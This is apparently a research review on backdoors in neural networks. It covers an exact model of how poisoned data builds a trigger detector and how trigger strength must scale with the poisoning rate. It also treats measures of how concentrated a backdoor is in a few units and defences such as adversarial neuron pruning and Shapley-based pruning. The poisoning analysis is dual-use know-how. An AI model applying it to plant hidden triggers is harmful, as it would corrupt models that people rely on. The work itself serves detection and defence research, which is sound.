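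They also used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. For the ordinary patch attack, it highlighted a small area around the patch. For the other attacks, it highlighted large areas of the original picture, so they conclude that these predictions rely on "distributed features". But these features are distributed over the *image*, and a prediction that uses the whole image could still depend on a few channels.

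The argument from early learning therefore applies mainly to attacks in which the trigger alone determines the label. Most early studies of backdoored classifiers used such attacks.

### A model that can be solved exactly

The evidence so far shows that networks learn such triggers easily, but not what they build in order to detect them. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, study a model small enough to solve exactly. It has two classes, whose inputs form two round clouds of points centred on μ and −μ. The attacker takes a fraction π of the positive class, shifts each of these points by α in a direction v, and relabels them as negative. This leaves three clusters:

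| Cluster | Share of the data | Centre | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean positive | (1 − π)/2 | μ | +1 |
| Clean negative | 1/2 | −μ | −1 |
| Poisoned | π/2 | μ + αv | −1 |

Here v is the trigger and α is its strength. To keep the formulas short, assume that the noise within each cluster has standard deviation 1 in every direction and that v is perpendicular to μ, which means a clean classifier would ignore the trigger. The full theory also covers other cases.

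The classifier is a single "quadratic neuron":

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The model predicts the positive class when f(x) is above zero. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second is the square of how far the input lies along a direction u, multiplied by β/2. Training adjusts w, β and c to minimise the average squared difference between f(x) and the label.

Without poisoned data, training sets β to zero. The two clean clusters are mirror images of each other, so (u·x)² has the same distribution in both and does nothing to tell them apart. Poisoning changes this only if u overlaps with the trigger. If u is perpendicular to v, the squared term looks the same in all three clusters, and β is still zero. If u has an overlap h = u·v with the trigger and none with μ, then for small π

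β ≈ −π(αh)² × (1 + 2S²) / (2 + 2S²),

where S is the length of μ. The negative sign means that inputs far along u are pushed towards the target class, so the neuron has become a trigger detector.

This is also why u turns towards the trigger when training can adjust it. The squared term can reduce the error only by picking out the poisoned cluster, which requires some overlap with v. Seddik and Seddik set u equal to the trigger direction to obtain an exact solution, but they also trained u along with everything else. With S = 1.5 and π = 0.1, u had an overlap of 0.95 with the trigger (1 would be perfect alignment) at a trigger strength of 4. At a strength of 16, u had tilted partly towards μ and the overlap was 0.64. In both cases the ASR was within 0.03 of the best that any choice of u could achieve. Training therefore does find a good detector, although perfect alignment is an idealisation,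 particularly for strong triggers.

The model also shows how much this detector helps an attacker. Without the squared term, it describes a network that can't adjust its features. In that network, the poisoned points tilt w away from the trigger direction by an amount proportional to πα, where π is the share of poisoned points and α is how far they have moved. A triggered test input has moved by α in that direction, so its output changes by roughly πα × α = πα². To keep the attack equally successful as π shrinks, the attacker must keep πα² constant, so α must grow as π^(−1/2).

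With the squared term and u aligned with the trigger, β is proportional to πα². The squared term is about α² for a triggered input, so the output changes by roughly πα² × α² = πα⁴. To keep this change constant as π shrinks, the attacker only has to increase α in proportion to π^(−1/4).

With 100 times fewer poisoned samples, the trigger must therefore be 10 times stronger in the first case (the square root of 100) but only about 3.2 times stronger in the second (the fourth root). For S = 1.5 and a target ASR of 90%, the paper's small-π formulas give these strengths, in standard deviations of the noise:

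| Poisoned share of the positive class | Without feature learning | With feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 18.8 |

In both cases clean accuracy changes only by an amount of order π², so a defender who measures it will notice almost no difference. Even with feature learning the attack can't be perfect, because the noise always pushes a few triggered inputs back across the boundary. As π becomes small, both versions approach the same maximum ASR, about 98.5% for S = 1.5.

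Seddik and Seddik compared these predictions with trained models and found slopes close to −1/2 and −1/4. For the image datasets, they estimated the mean and covariance of two classes, such as ships and birds, and drew artificial samples from Gaussian distributions with those values. They also set u from the trigger in advance, so the model did not have to find this direction. The comparison therefore tests the formulas on realistic covariances, but not on real photographs.

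A separate experiment, closer to practice, compared a neural network trained with its features effectively frozen to one trained with features that could adapt. The network with adaptable features could be backdoored with a weaker trigger at every poisoning rate, on artificial data and on three image datasets.

The theory convincingly explains why training would build a dedicated trigger detector, but it doesn't predict how many units the detector will occupy. The model has only one nonlinear neuron, so the detector sits in one neuron by construction. If that neuron were replaced with 100 neurons that all had the same direction u and a curvature of β/100 each, the output f(x) would be the same for every input. Both versions would have the same clean accuracy, ASR and loss, so the theory gives no reason to expect training to use one neuron rather than 100.

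### Few directions or few units

Whether training concentrates a solution in one unit or spreads it over many depends on how the units grow. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) studies networks that start training with very small weights. These networks often learn in stages, with the loss staying flat, dropping suddenly and then levelling off again. At each stage, the network computes something that a much narrower network could compute, first one with a single unit, then one with two, and so on. The paper calls a solution simple if it needs few *effective* units.

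But a network can have one effective unit in two ways. Either one unit is large and the others are close to zero, or many units are active and all respond to the same direction in the input. An ablation study would show that the behaviour is highly concentrated in the first network, but might have to remove most of the layer to stop it in the second.

Which of these happens depends on the type of unit. In a linear network, units grow together because each unit's weights grow at a rate proportional to their current size. In a quadratic network, growth speeds up more sharply as a unit gets larger, so a small head start lets one unit take over. For example, if two units start at sizes 0.02 and 0.01 and growth is proportional to size, the smaller one will have reached 0.5 when the larger one reaches 1. If growth is proportional to the square of size, the smaller one will still be just below 0.02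 at that point.

In experiments by Zhang, Saxe and Latham, a single unit became dominant in quadratic networks and in a simplified form of attention, where the units are heads. In linear networks and in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, many units aligned in the same direction. The 2026 conference version of their paper draws the same distinction between stages that come from the data, which lead to low-rank weights (few directions), and stages that come from the random starting weights, which lead to sparse weights (few units).

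ResNets use ReLU units, but the exact model uses a quadratic neuron, which belongs to the family in which one unit dominates. The model may therefore show more concentration than training would produce in an ordinary image classifier.

Other theoretical work on ReLU networks also finds few directions. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, prove that when a two-layer network starts with small weights, its most prominent neurons soon cluster around a few directions. They describe these neurons as a small set, but their theorem fixes the directions, which depend on the data and not on the width of the layer, so a wider network could have many more neurons pointing in each one. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, find a similar bias towards low-rank weights in the deeper layers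 of deep networks at the very start of training. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, define simplicity bias as dependence on a low-dimensional projection of the input, which places no limit on the number of neurons involved.

Training choices can also remove the effect. Zhang, Saxe and Latham note that the same architectures can learn smoothly rather than in stages if they start from different weights. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), linear networks trained with ordinary gradient descent learned one direction at a time, and simplified attention learned one head at a time. Neither happened with a simplified version of Muon, a recent alternative to the usual rule for updating weights. If these theories explain why triggers are concentrated, the same poisoned data could produce a concentrated backdoor with one optimiser and a diffuse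 one with another.

If a network learns the trigger in its first few epochs, when the main task uses hardly any units, there is no obvious reason for the trigger to end up in *spare* units. The idea that triggers settle in spare units makes more sense when an attacker poisons the fine-tuning of a network that has already learned its main task. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* offers some support for this difference. In a two-dimensional plot of internal features, images with a patch formed a fairly isolated group in a network that had already been trained on clean data, but were thoroughly mixed with clean images in a network trained from scratch. This evidence is suggestive at most, because such plots can distort distances.

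The most direct evidence against inferring that an easily learned trigger uses few units comes from networks trained on easy and hard features together. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network to report two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer's activations. Across a wider set of features, the harder ones tended to have sparser representations. If a trigger is an easy feature, this suggests that it should involve more units than the features of the main task.

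Learning order explains part of the difference. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, although the easy feature still dominated. An easy trigger that the network learns before the main task would have both advantages.

This result may not carry over directly to backdoors. In the same study, features present in only 10% of the examples accounted for less variation than equally difficult features present in half of them, and a trigger usually appears in a small share of the training data. The bias also varied with architecture. In one experiment, the most strongly represented feature was colour, the easiest, in plain convolutional networks, but shape, the hardest, in ResNets. A trigger is both easy and rare, and the study did not test that combination in a poisoned classifier. It also mainly measured the networks' activity rather than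 whether that activity was necessary for their outputs.

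## How is concentration measured?

To measure concentration, a researcher first estimates how much each unit contributed to an output, then summarises how uneven those contributions are. The summary is arithmetic, although different formulas can rank the same inputs differently. Estimating the contributions takes more judgement, and a poor choice of method can make a concentrated backdoor look diffuse, or a diffuse one look concentrated.

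### One layer, three inputs

Consider a layer of eight channels just before the output of an image classifier. In many classifiers, each class score at this point is a weighted sum of the channels' average activations. Channel i therefore contributes cᵢ = wᵢaᵢ to the winning score, where aᵢ is its activation and wᵢ is its weight for the winning class. In these three invented cases, the contributions always add up to 7.0:

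| Input | Contributions, largest first |
|---|---|
| Clean image | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 |
| Triggered image | 6.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Clean image of a class with one strong detector | 5.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 |

The last row could be a class such as zebras, for which one channel detects stripes. Six common measures give these results:

| Measure | Clean image | Triggered image | Class with one strong detector |
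|---|---|---|---|
| Active channels | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Share held by the top channel | 17% | 86% | 71% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Effective number, from entropy | 7.8 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Participation ratio | 7.6 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Channels to remove before the class loses | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The **share of active units** is the number of channels with cᵢ > ε divided by the total number of channels, n. The table sets ε at 20% of the largest contribution, the rule Cai and colleagues applied to activations. Hurley and Rickard (2008) point out in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* that ε is crucial to this kind of count. With a fixed ε of 0.25, the three counts become 8, 2 and 5, so the zebra class no longer looks like the trigger.

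The **share held by the top k units** is (c₁ + … + c_k) ÷ (c₁ + … + cₙ), with the contributions in descending order. It is easy to interpret, but k is arbitrary, and the measure does not reflect how the rest is divided among the remaining units. For k = 3, the shares are 47%, 94% and 86%.

**Gini coefficient.** Economists use this to measure inequality of wealth. With the contributions in ascending order and C as their total,

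G = 1 − 2 Σₖ (cₖ ÷ C) × (n − k + ½) ÷ n.

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all units contribute equally and 1 − 1/n when one unit contributes everything, which is 0.875 for eight channels. Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures of sparsity against six criteria, most of them borrowed from the study of wealth, and only the Gini coefficient met all six. Two of the criteria are that moving some of a large contribution to a smaller one should reduce sparsity, and that doubling every contribution should leave it unchanged.

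One of those criteria causes a problem for measuring backdoors, because it requires sparsity to rise when units that contribute nothing are added. Adding eight idle channels to the example layer above would raise the clean image's coefficient from 0.13 to 0.56, although the network would work as before. In the face network that Liu and colleagues built with decoy neurons, about 84% of a layer was idle on every input, so the coefficient there would be at least 0.84 for both clean and triggered faces. Comparing Gini coefficients across layers with different proportions of idle units is therefore misleading.

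Let pᵢ = cᵢ ÷ C be channel i's share of the total. The entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and e^H is the effective number of channels.

**Participation ratio.** This is another effective number:

PR = (c₁ + … + cₙ)² ÷ (c₁² + … + cₙ²).

For the triggered image, the participation ratio is 49 ÷ 36.235, or about 1.4. If k channels contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, both the participation ratio and e^H equal k, and idle channels affect neither. Weak channels have little effect on the participation ratio because it squares each contribution, but they raise e^H more. On the triggered image, the seven weak channels together supply 14% of the score, which is enough to raise e^H to 1.9.

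These formulas break down when some contributions are negative. If two channels contribute +10 and −9, the participation ratio is 1 ÷ 181, or less than a hundredth of a channel. The usual remedy is to take absolute values first, which gives 2.0.

With many inputs, it is better to compute the measure for each input and then average the results than to average the contributions first. If each of ten classes had its own channel, every image would have a participation ratio of 1, but the averaged contributions would have a ratio of 10.

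An **ablation curve** plots the attack success rate that remains, ASR(k), after the k highest-ranked units are removed. A convenient summary is the smallest k for which ASR(k) is at most half of ASR(0). A single image has no ASR, so the table instead gives the number of channels that must be removed before the winning class scores below the runner-up, assuming the runner-up's score stays at 3.5.

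Pruning units in ranked order is the only one of the six measures that directly tests whether the attack needs them, but the result depends heavily on the ranking. In *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, Guan, Tu and colleagues (2021) removed backdoors by pruning about 1% of a network's neurons, ranked by Shapley value, a measure of each neuron's contribution to the attack. With the ranking from *Fine-Pruning*, they had to prune about 25%. A pruning curve gives only an upper limit on how many units the attack needs, because a better ranking might stop the attack after fewer units are pruned.

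The curve can also be computed by removing the weakest units first, which tests whether the strongest units are sufficient. In the example, the triggered image keeps its predicted class with only its strongest channel, and the clean image keeps its class with its four strongest. The two removal orders agree here because the channels' contributions are additive. They disagreed widely in *Neural Cleanse*, where the backdoor was redundant.

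On every measure in the table, the zebra class is much closer to the triggered image than to the other clean image. A defender who flagged anything with a participation ratio below 2 would flag the zebra class along with the trigger. Real networks also contain clean classes that depend on a few filters. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, found that removing 20 of the 17,216 filters in an unpoisoned image classifier cut its accuracy on carousels to 8%. A low participation ratio is therefore a reason to examine a feature, but does not by itself identify a backdoor.

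### Where the contributions come from

In the example, channel i adds exactly wᵢaᵢ to the score. The contribution of a channel further from the output is harder to define, because later layers transform its activation.

Measuring activations, or how much they change when the trigger appears, takes the least compute. But activity alone doesn't show that the output depends on a unit.

Guan, Liang and He, in *Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing* (2024), tested how much this matters. Their defender has a backdoored network and 100 unlabelled images, ten of which carry the trigger. The method picks out the six most suspicious images and uses them to decide which neurons to prune. This table gives the ASR that remained on CIFAR-10 when they located the neurons by activation and when they used Shapley values:

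| Attack | No defence | Activation | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 90.22% | 51.53% | 2.51% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 86.74% | 35.74% | 2.72% |
| SIG (fence-like pattern) | 91.47% | 18.10% | 2.77% |
| WaNet (warping) | 89.91% | 0.50% | 0.78% |
| Average over seven attacks | 88.18% | 16.37% | 2.32% |

Activation worked well for the warping trigger and poorly for the patch trigger. This is surprising because much of the early evidence for concentration came from activations in patch-triggered networks. But this was a hard test of activation as a measure, since some of the six suspicious images could be clean and an average over so few images is noisy.

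Gradient attribution takes the rest of the network into account. It multiplies each activation by the gradient of the score with respect to that activation, cᵢ ≈ aᵢ × ∂s/∂aᵢ, to estimate how much the score would fall if the unit were set to zero. One backward pass gives the estimates for all units. But the gradient describes only very small changes. If the score has levelled off, so that a slightly weaker activation makes no difference, the estimate is zero even if removing the unit would change the score. A common remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the ablated activation and the real one.

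The averaged version is still an approximation. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, compared such scores with the exact effect of ablating single connections in GPT-2, a small language model. On a graph of 325 connections, the rank correlation between the two was 0.545, against −0.055 for a random ranking. This is enough to find many of the important connections, but errors in the scores will carry over into any participation ratio computed from them.

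Single ablation measures the exact drop in performance when unit i is removed: cᵢ = V(N) − V(N without i), where V(S) is the network's performance when only the units in S are working and N is the set of all units. For a backdoor, V would be the attack success rate (ASR). This requires one experiment per unit, and it fails to show a unit's contribution when another unit can take over.

### Duplicate channels and Shapley values

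If a backdoor acts through two identical channels, and either is enough to produce the target output, ablating one channel at a time will show a contribution of zero for each, even though ablating both would disable the attack.

Shapley values avoid this by considering each unit in many different company. The idea comes from game theory, where it is a way of dividing a group's winnings among its members. Imagine switching the units on one at a time in a random order and crediting each with the improvement it brings. A unit's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

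φᵢ = average over orders of [V(S with i) − V(S)],

where S is the set of units already on when i's turn comes. For the duplicates there are two orders. If A comes first, it raises ASR from 0 to 1 and B adds nothing. If B comes first, the credit goes to B. Each channel therefore has a Shapley value of ½.

Ghorbani and Zou find this division attractive because interchangeable units get equal credit, a unit that never affects performance gets none, and the credits add up to the performance of the whole network. It is the only rule with these properties under which a unit's credit for a sum of performance measures equals the sum of its credits for each measure.

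Shapley values do lose some information, which becomes clear when the two duplicates are compared with two partners that only work together. To include gradients in the comparison, let the duplicates produce an output of min(1, A + B) and the partners max(0, A + B − 1), with both channels at 1:

| Method | Duplicates (either is enough) | Partners (both needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
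| Gradient × activation | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient averaged from 0 to 1 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

Shapley values identify the right channels in both cases, and the participation ratio is correctly 2. But a defender can't tell from these measures whether removing one channel would stop the attack without also ablating the pair.

Single ablation can miss many important connections in real networks too. Senthil Kumar's method trains a language model to carry out a behaviour through as few connections as possible. One behaviour was completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Removing all the retained connections (the circuit) at once reduced accuracy on that task from 99% to 52%, about the level of guessing, while removing the same number of random connections left it at 98%. Yet across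 the four behaviours tested, only 2.5% to 15% of a typical circuit's connections lowered accuracy by five percentage points or more when removed one at a time, and none did in the largest circuit.

Shapley values can't be computed exactly for a network with thousands of neurons, because there are too many orders in which the neurons could be removed. Guan, Liang and He estimated them from only 40 random orders. For each order, they started from the complete network, removed neurons one at a time and recorded how much ASR fell at each step. They also computed a second set of values using clean accuracy instead of ASR, then pruned neurons that ranked high for the attack and low for accuracy.

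Each accuracy value is the average size of the changes, ignoring their signs. With signs included, a neuron that helps in some combinations and harms in others could average out near zero and look safe to remove.

Both of these Shapley defences save time by abandoning a removal order once performance has collapsed, which happens after only a small part of the network is removed. Stopping early partly brings back the problem of duplicates. Removing a duplicate lowers ASR only if the other copy has already been removed, which is true in half of all complete orders. If the attack usually collapses after 10% of the neurons are removed, then among the orders that reach a given duplicate before the collapse, the other copy will have been removed first in only about one in twenty. The estimate for each duplicate would then be about 0.05 instead of 0.5.

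Guan, Tu and colleagues introduced their method for speed, but it also reduces this problem. After 30 random orders, they tend to remove the neurons with the highest estimates so far near the start of each later order, so suspected duplicates are more likely to be removed together. With 50 orders in total, 46 of their top 50 neurons were among the top 70 in a calculation with 5,000 orders, compared with 27 for a bandit method similar to Ghorbani and Zou's.

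The rankings also worked on triggers other than patches. For WaNet on traffic signs, pruning followed by brief fine-tuning on one clean image per class reduced ASR from 98.10% to 0.93%, while clean accuracy fell from 98.21% to 97.54%. Guan, Tu and colleagues conclude that even attacks whose trigger differs from image to image rely on a small number of sensitive neurons. Their results support the necessity part of the hypothesis quite well. They don't establish that ordinary classes are different, because the researchers didn't try to remove an ordinary class by pruning the same share of neurons.

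A different approach is to learn which units to keep by training a mask over them, which researchers have used mainly on language models.

### Zero or average

Ablation also requires a choice of what to put in a unit's place. The contributions in the eight-channel example assume zero. Suppose instead that each channel contributes 0.7 on average over clean images, and that the researcher measures each contribution as the difference from that average. The clean image's contributions become 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1. Using absolute values, the participation ratios change as follows:

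| Input | Compared with zero | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| Triggered image | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Class with one strong detector | 1.9 | 2.6 |

With mean ablation, the gap between the clean and triggered images is much smaller, and the zebra class looks slightly more concentrated than the trigger. The weak channels on the triggered image are well below their average, and mean ablation counts those shortfalls as contributions. Zero ablation measures how much each channel contributes to the score, while mean ablation measures how that contribution differs from the channel's average. Both are reasonable, but a comparison between two networks has to use the same method for each.

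Setting a unit's activation to zero can give the rest of the network an input unlike any in its training, and the network may then fail because the input is unusual rather than because the unit mattered. Ghorbani and Zou instead fix a filter's output at its average over a set of validation images, so that later layers still receive a signal of roughly the usual size. Senthil Kumar replaces each activation with one from a matched prompt that has a different answer. The choice between zero and the average hardly matters for a unit that responds only to the trigger, because its average on clean inputs is already close to zero.

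For backdoors, the average has to be computed from clean inputs. If half of the images carried the trigger, the strong channel's average contribution would be 3.35. Replacing its 6.0 with 3.35 would leave the target class with a score of 4.35, still above the runner-up's 3.5, so the researcher might conclude that the channel was unnecessary. Replacing it with the clean average of 0.7 lowers the score to 1.7, and the attack fails.

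### How units and directions change the answer

All these measures depend on what counts as one unit. If 100 identical channels contributing 0.06 each replaced the strong channel in the triggered example, the score would still be 7.0, but the participation ratio would rise from 1.4 to 82.

Senthil Kumar's results show that measured concentration can depend on how a network is divided into components. For the task of completing a sentence with the right name, the smallest circuit in GPT-2 had 58 of 2,041 possible connections (2.8%) when each attention head counted as a separate component. In an earlier set of runs that treated all the heads in a layer as one component, it had 13 of 325 (4.0%). The behaviour therefore looks more concentrated with the heads grouped when measured by number of connections, but less concentrated when measured by share of possible connections.

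The choice of basis, meaning the directions along which activations are measured, matters just as much. If two channels each have an activation of 3 and a weight of 1, each contributes 3 to the score, and the participation ratio is 2. The same activations can also be measured along two diagonal axes, in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Along these axes, the activations are 3√2 and 0 and the weights are √2 and 0. The contributions are then 6 and 0, so the participation ratio is 1, even though the network has not changed.

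A trigger's average effect on a layer is a single vector, however many channels the trigger affects, so a researcher can always choose a basis in which that vector lies along one axis. The claim that a trigger acts along one direction in *some* basis is therefore trivial unless the researcher fixed the basis without using the trigger.

Channels are a natural unit for measuring concentration in an ordinary convolutional layer because the non-linear function acts on each channel separately, so rotating the axes would change what the network computes. In a language model's residual stream, the learned weights that read from and write to the stream could absorb a rotation, so there is much less reason to use individual coordinates as the units. Learned feature directions are an alternative, but they depend on the data and settings used to find them. If that data included triggered inputs, the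 method might have learned a separate direction for the trigger, which would make the backdoor look concentrated.

### The participation ratio of a circuit

Senthil Kumar also applies the participation ratio to connections. Each connection runs from the output of one component, such as an attention head, to the input of a later one. The averaged gradient method gives each connection a score, and the participation ratio of these scores is the effective number of connections that carry the behaviour. For the name-completion task, the results before any extra training were:

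| Model | Participation ratio | Possible connections | Ratio as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50.7 | 2,041 | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 331.0 | 8,993 | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,017.7 | 43,993 | 2.3% |

The effective number is twenty times as large in Qwen3-4B as in GPT-2, but the share is about the same. Anyone comparing backdoors in large and small models would need to report both. None of these behaviours involves a trigger, so the figures give a rough idea of how concentrated ordinary behaviour can look on this measure.

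*Circuit Condensation* uses the participation ratio mainly as a control. The method alternates between removing weak connections and training the model to reproduce its original outputs without them. To test whether the training alone concentrated the behaviour, Senthil Kumar repeated it without removing any connections. The ratio typically ended at 0.99 times its starting value, and it stayed within 15% of that value in 92 of 96 runs. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task had more effect, lowering the ratio to 0.76 of its starting value in 23 of 32 combinations of task and model.

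The effective number of connections, given by the participation ratio, can differ from the number a behaviour needs. For completing Python documentation in Qwen3-1.7B, the ratio was 97.5, but the smallest circuit the method found, after the model was trained specifically to use fewer connections, had 475. The method can stop too early, so fewer might have been enough. However, a few hundred connections with small scores can be necessary together and still barely affect the ratio.

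### Loops in a graph of correlated neurons

Zheng and colleagues used a topological measure to find links between early and late layers in backdoored networks. The measure uses correlations between neurons rather than contributions. The distance between two neurons is 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their activations.

Raising the distance threshold for linking neurons adds more links. Whenever three neurons are all linked to one another, the triangle between them counts as filled in. At some threshold, a chain of links may close into a loop with a hole in the middle. At a higher threshold, filled triangles cover the hole. The difference between the two thresholds is the loop's persistence.

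For example, suppose four neurons are arranged in a square, with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours and 0.4 between opposite corners. If distance is one minus correlation, the four sides appear at a distance of 0.4 and form a loop. The diagonals appear at 0.6 and fill it in, so the loop's persistence is 0.2.

Persistence measures how the network's activity is organised, not how many units are involved. If each of the four neurons had 100 exact copies, the copies would be at distance zero from one another, and the loop would appear and disappear at the same thresholds. A backdoor that used four neurons could therefore have the same persistence as one that used four hundred.

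This measure can still be useful for detection. In practice a defender doesn't have triggered inputs, so Zheng and colleagues take a few clean images and alter one pixel or small patch at a time, which gives them inputs varied enough to compute the correlations. They then compute twelve topological features for each network, such as the greatest persistence, and train a small classifier on networks already known to be clean or backdoored.

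The detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random backdoored network above a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance. For ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the detector scored 0.97, compared with 0.81 for a classifier that used the correlations directly. On networks from a public competition, the detector scored 0.87 for one architecture and 0.69 for another.

Dolatabadi and colleagues extended the measurements to eight attacks, training 70 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for each. They averaged the persistence of the five most persistent loops in each network:

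| Training data | Average persistence | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.099 | 0.025 |
| WaNet (warping) | 0.108 | 0.036 |
| Blend (a picture mixed into the image) | 0.119 | 0.029 |
| BadNets (patch) | 0.176 | 0.032 |
| Label-consistent (clean-label) | 0.195 | 0.029 |

All eight attacks raised the average, but WaNet raised it by much less than clean networks normally differ from one another, so nobody could reliably identify an individual WaNet network from this number.

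Persistent loops aren't specific to backdoors either. Dolatabadi and colleagues also trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where far more of the blond people are women than men. The average was 0.138 for networks trained in the usual way and 0.088 for networks trained to rely less on gender.

They found another difference with "unlearnable" data, images with faint patterns added so that a network learns the patterns instead of the content. All six kinds they tested raised the average persistence of the loops in ResNet-18 networks, but four of the six lowered it in DenseNet-121 networks. A detector would therefore have to learn separately for each architecture whether a rise or a fall is suspicious.

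## How can a shortcut be found when the trigger is unknown?

Directly measuring how concentrated a backdoor is in a few neurons or channels requires inputs that contain the trigger, but a defender usually has only the suspect network and perhaps a few hundred clean images. Several methods therefore disturb the network or look for unusual weights, and treat whatever stands out as the likely backdoor.

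Many of these methods work well, but their success does not always show that backdoors use few units. A disturbance can expose a backdoor because the network is unusually sensitive to the disturbance, and a network can be sensitive whether the trigger acts through one channel or hundreds.

### Scaling the weights until the backdoor appears

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) relies on the fact that small changes to a network's neurons can cause mistakes, just as small changes to an image can. Wu and Wang, in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, multiply each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, so that its output becomes

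h = φ((1 + δ)w·a + (1 + ξ)b),

where a is the output of the previous layer. Each neuron has its own δ and ξ, which must lie between −ε and ε. The limit ε is called the budget. A gradient search then finds the values that most increase the loss on clean images.

Suppose that on a clean image w·a is 0.5 and b is −0.6. Their sum is −0.1, so a ReLU neuron outputs zero. With a budget of 0.4, the search can raise w·a to 0.7 and b to −0.36, and the neuron then outputs 0.34. If this neuron normally responds to the trigger, the rest of the network receives part of the signal that the trigger would have produced.

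Wu and Wang ran the search on three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. One was clean, one had a patch backdoor, and one had an "input-aware" backdoor, whose trigger differs from image to image. The backdoored networks made more mistakes than the clean one at the same budget. In most of those mistakes, they predicted the target class, although none of the images carried a trigger.

The backdoor itself seems to cause the drift to the target class, rather than the unequal class sizes. Relabelling the poisoned images had left 7,250 training examples in the target class and 4,750 in each of the others, but a clean network trained on equally unbalanced data had almost the same error rate as the ordinary clean network. A network backdoored with SIG, a clean-label attack that leaves the classes balanced, also drifted to the target class.

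This doesn't show that only a few neurons are responsible, because the search disturbs all the neurons at once. Suppose one channel adds 1.0 to the target class's score in one network, while 100 channels add 0.01 each in another. Scaling the channels by 1.4 raises the score by 0.4 in both networks.

Another explanation doesn't involve particular neurons. *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware* (2020) reports that as more random noise is added to images, a backdoored network's target class acts as a "sink" that attracts confident predictions. If a network defaults to the target class whenever its input or internal signals are unusual, disturbing either one could make its predictions drift toward that class, however many units the trigger uses.

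### Pruning the neurons that react

To turn the search into a defence, Wu and Wang give each neuron a mask m between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept). They then look for the masks that minimise

α L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) max L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b),

where L is the loss on clean images, the maximum is over all δ and ξ within the budget, and ⊙ means that each neuron's number multiplies all of that neuron's weights. The first term rewards accuracy on clean images. The second penalises masks that leave the network easy to disrupt, so training lowers the masks of neurons that a disturbance can exploit.

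The masks start at 1. For each batch of clean images, the program picks a random disturbance, uses one gradient step to make it more harmful, and then adjusts the masks but not the network's weights. After 2,000 batches, it removes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2. The standard settings are α = 0.2 and ε = 0.4. 500 clean images are enough to fit the masks because ResNet-18 has only 4,810 neurons, counting each channel as one, compared with about 11 million weights.

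Wu and Wang compared ANP with *Fine-Pruning*, which removes the neurons that are quietest on clean images and then retrains the network. Both methods used the same 500 images. The table gives the ASR for six attacks, averaged over five runs:

| Attack | No defence | *Fine-Pruning* | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 99.97% | 5.34% | 0.45% |
| Blend (random pixels mixed into the image) | 100% | 65.39% | 0.46% |
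| Input-aware, one target class | 98.49% | 20.73% | 0.88% |
| Input-aware, all-to-all | 92.88% | 32.36% | 0.86% |
| Clean-label patch | 99.94% | 3.40% | 3.98% |
| SIG (fence-like pattern) | 94.26% | 0.32% | 0.28% |

Clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.47 percentage points with ANP and 2.00 with *Fine-Pruning*.

The 65% ASR for Blend with 500 clean images may reflect the shortage of data for retraining as much as the location of the backdoor, so it may not be strong evidence that the backdoor worked without quiet neurons. With 5,000 clean images, *Fine-Pruning* reduced the ASR for Blend to 0.38%, and retraining without any pruning reduced it to 0.86%. The ANP figure is easier to interpret because ANP only removes neurons.

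To stop the Blend attack, ANP removed 233 neurons, or 4.8% of the total. Other runs on the same attack removed similar numbers with very different results:

| Budget ε | Gradient steps per disturbance | Neurons removed | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 65.19% | 93.62% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 235 | 1.06% | 92.95% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 0.46% | 93.44% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 31.34% | 94.28% |

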